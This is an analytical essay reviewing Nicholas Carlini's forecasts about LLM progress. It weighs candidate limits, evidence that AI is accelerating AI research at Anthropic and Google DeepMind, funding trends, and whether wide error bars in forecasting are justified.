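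Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while writing it. Programmers normally use the term for work by people who have not seen the original code, and Lattner says Claude's training data clearly included the code of GCC and LLVM. He considers it ridiculous to criticise the model for learning from them, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang. But he takes more seriously the reports that it reproduced standard files that closely resemble existing ones, and says the law has no clear boundary between learning and copying in such cases.

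## "My Thoughts on the Future of 'AI'": the case for wide uncertainty

Carlini left predictions out of the 2024 essay and turned to them in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic. He wrote that two very different futures would not surprise him. In one, LLMs outperform human experts at most or all economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years (March 2028 to March 2030). In the other, the best models of 2030 are cheaper and more capable than those of 2025, but the improvements are ordinary and leave the world much the same. Carlini expected something in between. He thought it was a mistake to rule out either extreme and recommended "very wide error bars", meaning that a forecaster should give both a meaningful probability.

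He says this made him a naysayer among San Francisco's alignment researchers and a crazy enthusiast among ordinary programmers. He appealed to intuition more than technical argument because he suspects that most people choose a belief first and then look for evidence.

### The missing law

Sceptics sometimes compare LLMs to a tower built to reach the moon. A taller tower gets closer, and a hot air balloon closer still, but only a rocket can arrive. AI researchers have overestimated their methods before. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky promised a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and researchers also put their hopes in expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules. Carlini used to find the comparison convincing. He now objects that physics explains why towers and balloons can't reach the moon, but nobody has found a similar law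 for LLMs. Sceptics name an ability they say models will never have, and when a model acquires it, they name another. About six months before the essay, people were saying that nothing would improve much on GPT-4. Then OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's r1 showed how much models gain from training to reason in many steps.

This means the sceptic can't be certain, but a limit can exist before anyone understands it. Carlini partly agrees. He still believes that something fundamental will stop exponential growth, but admits that he has "no earthly idea" what it will be and no evidence that it exists. The limit could be like the one in his example of vacuum tubes. Nobody could have fitted a million tubes into a square inch, but computers kept improving because engineers switched to transistors. LLMs could have a similar limit, and researchers could still get past it with another kind of system.

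Carlini is also unsure which side bears the burden of proof. Anyone who says that a machine can do everything a person can do, only better, should have to prove it. But if a trend has held over a millionfold increase in scale and someone predicts it will hold over another thousandfold, perhaps the doubter should explain why it will break. The question matters less than he suggests, because forecasters don't have to assume either side is right by default and can instead give each outcome a probability and update it as evidence comes in.

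### Four candidate limits

Carlini asks readers who believe in a limit to commit to a specific one, and offers four candidates. He thought three of them were already partly wrong.

One argument is that LLMs can't learn from little data, so they could never learn a board game from its rules or a programming language from its manual. Carlini replied that o3 had solved puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from fewer than four examples, although at great expense. A later version makes the solver work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments by acting in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it with *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's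 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to his *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A trained model can therefore learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar environment quickly. Training still takes far more data than a person needs. Carlini accepts this and answers only that the data won't run out in the next few years.

Carlini cites research that contradicts another possible limit on LLMs, that a model can't produce anything better than the best of its training data. In that research, LLMs trained on weak players' chess games came to play better than any of those players. This can happen when weak players make different mistakes, because a model that prefers the most common move avoids many of them. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check removes the limit for those problems, because it rewards correct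 answers whatever the original text was like. It is still uncertain how far the gains carry over to open-ended work, where nobody can write such a check.

An LLM performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. The argument from bounded computation concludes that it can't solve problems that need more steps, but the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back. If a token takes C operations, an answer of T tokens takes roughly C × T. Carlini concedes that a model can handle only a few hundred thousand tokens at once, but replies that an ordinary computer has finite memory too. Agents can also pass work on through files, as they did in the C compiler project. Long answers cost money, though. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's model averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, at $1.99 a task even with a 50% discount.

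Carlini thought the last barrier might be producing new knowledge. It is also the hardest to define, because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem. He describes his own recent research this way, as applying codebreaking techniques to language models and network security to the collection of training data. As late as February 2026, Lattner found nothing new in the design of the C compiler.

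Later that year AI produced first-rate new mathematics. In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis was that the time any algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions on n yes/no variables can all hold together, must grow like 2 to the power cn for some constant c greater than zero. The refutation is an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Anthropic posted its own version in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the core of which an internal Claude model found without human input. In December Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample, which *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* described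 in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* A sceptic can still call these proofs recombinations of known ideas, but that description also fits most proofs by mathematicians.

### Complaints he used to make himself

Carlini repeats his 2024 answer to people who laugh at a model for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", which is that weak spots don't make a tool useless. He also proposes a test. He would gladly write a paper with anyone who could list simple problems that people find trivial but no model could solve in the near future, and then wait a year or two to see whether models solve them. He gave the models about a 70% chance of succeeding. ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a test, and models took eight months to solve most or all of it.

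Carlini answers the complaint that LLMs don't understand anything by saying that nobody asks whether the chess program Stockfish understands chess. This answer is enough for judging whether a program is useful at something people have watched it do. It helps less when they must decide whether to trust the program in a situation nobody has tested.

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. While Carlini was writing the essay, Claude kept reporting spelling mistakes that weren't there. He points out that people already expect errors on the internet and that programmers can check code by running it. This check is weaker than he implies, because his fifty conversations contain several errors that running the code did not reveal. He worries most about a model that hallucinates so rarely that companies put it in charge of important decisions, until one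 mistake causes a catastrophe.

Carlini recommends that anyone still unimpressed write down the least impressive result that would change their mind and look at it again in a year or two. He rules out P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, because solving it would impress anybody. The new 3-SAT algorithm is much faster than experts thought possible, but falls just short of settling P versus NP. A sceptic who had chosen the Exponential Time Hypothesis in March 2025 would have had to concede within 20 months.

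### Models that help to build models

The essay's optimistic story is about technologies that help improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design better computers, which is partly why Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, lasted so long. Machinists likewise need fairly precise machines to make more precise ones.

Carlini thought LLMs might already be improving themselves by generating their own training data. To make r1, DeepSeek gave its earlier model v3 many hard problems, then trained it to do more of what led to right answers and less of what led to wrong ones. AlphaZero had learned Go in much the same way, by playing against itself. Some models were also writing small amounts of the code used to build or run models, but Carlini still considered rapid self-improvement somewhat unlikely.

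Carlini wrote that he would become much more sceptical of this future if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. This test was easy to pass, because by his own description r1 had almost done so already. Passing it is therefore only weak evidence about how far the process can go, although a failure would have been very informative.

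METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) now provides more direct evidence. Most of the evaluators judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and counting every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

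This is roughly the process Carlini described, although people still direct it. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. The public has to take much of the conclusion on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

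Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, although AI was automating parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company attributed the model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. Then, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI does much of the work in a lab that would otherwise have slowed down. The company may also have emphasised different things to different audiences, since faster self-improvement looks bad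 in a safety report and good in an interview about competition.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws much bolder conclusions from METR's result. Cotra works at METR, though not on this assessment, and came third in the forecasting survey for 2025. She treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and the overall rate of progress doubles, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, or three times as fast if the two had previously contributed equally. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the estimate to about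 ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar gain, about twelvefold. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, so the agreement adds little. METR's first trial had already shown how misleading such impressions can be. Cotra's main conclusion, that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, also requires the acceleration to produce further acceleration. A shortage of compute for experiments could prevent that, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

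### The space programme and the money

Carlini uses NASA's history to illustrate how AI progress could plateau. At its founding in 1958, the agency received 0.1% of the US federal budget. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. An observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the moon, but within another five years NASA's share of the budget had halved, and it never recovered. Carlini thinks AI companies also advance partly by spending more. The most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later, a rise of about fourfold a year.

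If progress plateaued, Carlini expected to see more models like GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released and which he judged only slightly better than GPT-4 on almost every benchmark. Training after the initial stage would add little, and funding might dry up in a year or two. He wondered whether Anthropic, his next employer, had held back Claude 3.5 Opus because it was not very impressive.

Progress has sped up rather than levelled off. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, whose advantage comes from the later training that Carlini thought might disappoint. On an index reported by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, up from 30 for Google's previous model above its lighter Flash class, released about seven months earlier. However, benchmarks may soon be less able to detect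 a plateau. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

The financial question is less settled. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Even the enthusiasts who took the 2025 survey underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion. NASA had a single funder and sold nothing from its moon landings, so the comparison with AI is weaker than it looked in March 2025.

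But investors can lose patience while the technology is still improving. On 5 November 2026, the day METR published its assessment, the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Lower share prices make it harder to raise money, but they don't show that funding has dried up, and an earlier fall was a poor guide to where the market was heading. When Nvidia lost 16% in November 2025, Marcus (2025), in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, suggested that the market was finally catching on, but the Nasdaq set a record the following October.

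In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) describes how AI progress could plateau without a technical limit or a panic. Around 1965 many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, but most still resemble the Boeing 747, because halving the length of a transatlantic flight wasn't worth the cost and noise of supersonic travel. Training costs are rising about fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At some point, he suggests, users may decide that a small, cheap model is good enough. This seems plausible for taco recipes, his own example, but less so for mathematics or AI research, where a better model can do work that a cheaper one can't.

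### The same uncertainty eight months later

By November 2025 Carlini had worked at Anthropic for eight months and still found both futures plausible. To show his audience what had changed, he used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The best models had scored 55% when it was presented at the previous year's conference, and they now scored 92%, so their error rate had fallen from 45% to 8%. He also gave reasons for caution. The questions cover only biology, physics and chemistry, and all of them are in English. They were also written to test people, and a question that separates good students from poor ones may not do the same for models. He still thought the improvement meant something.

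If models were about to stall, Carlini would tell researchers to ignore the more speculative dangers, but those dangers would deserve much more attention if models could soon do anything a person can. Since he couldn't tell which was true, he was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. His if-then statements are another way of preparing for both possibilities.

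### Can wide error bars be wrong?

The essay is hard to test by the standard Carlini set in his survey four months earlier. He says neither extreme would surprise him and he expects something in between, so no outcome in 2030 could prove him wrong. The only probability he states is the 70% on trivial tasks.

Wide error bars score worse than a confident forecast that turns out to be right. Suppose a forecaster gives one third each to a plateau, to something in between and to models beyond human experts. Under log loss, the rule Carlini used to score his quiz, that forecaster loses 1.10 whatever happens. A rival who gives 90% to one outcome and 5% to each of the others loses 0.11 if right and 3.00 if wrong, and so does better on average only if right more than about 66% of the time. Wide error bars are therefore the better choice when people who feel 90% sure are right less than about two times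 in three. The answers to the survey's question on competitive programming were at least that overconfident.

The analogies don't provide the missing numbers. Moore's law shows that a technology can help to improve itself for decades, and NASA's history shows that rapid growth can stop when the funding stops. Carlini could have picked other cases with other outcomes, and these two don't show which one LLMs resemble more. They do support his modest claim that neither outcome is absurd.

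A confident sceptic would reply that the pattern of failures is enough evidence, even without a physical law. Marcus used the moon comparison himself in 2012, when he called deep learning a better ladder that wouldn't necessarily get you to the moon. He argues that hundreds of models have shared the same faults, including hallucination and unreliable reasoning, and that these are inherent in the technology. The proofs of late 2026 are strong evidence against this in mathematics. Marcus could answer that proof checkers and other tools did part of the work, which would fit his view that LLMs are only part of the solution. That answer would defend his theory about LLMs, but not his claim that they are a "trillion dollar experiment that has failed".

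Confident forecasters of rapid progress object to the slow end of the range. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that METR's result should have surprised nobody, because people inside the laboratories had been saying much the same for months. But it surprised specialists. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Their surprise supports wide error bars, but it doesn't justify leaving the bars where they were. In March 2025 Carlini imagined progress continuing for a year or two before it stalled, so his plateau would have to begin by about March 2027, and there is no sign of it in the models.

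Anthropic has made a prediction that will be easier to check. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes what this forecast would mean in practice, including AI that could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough compute to automate them all at once. This is close to the more dramatic of Carlini's two futures, and it would arrive at least a year before the earliest date he gave for it.
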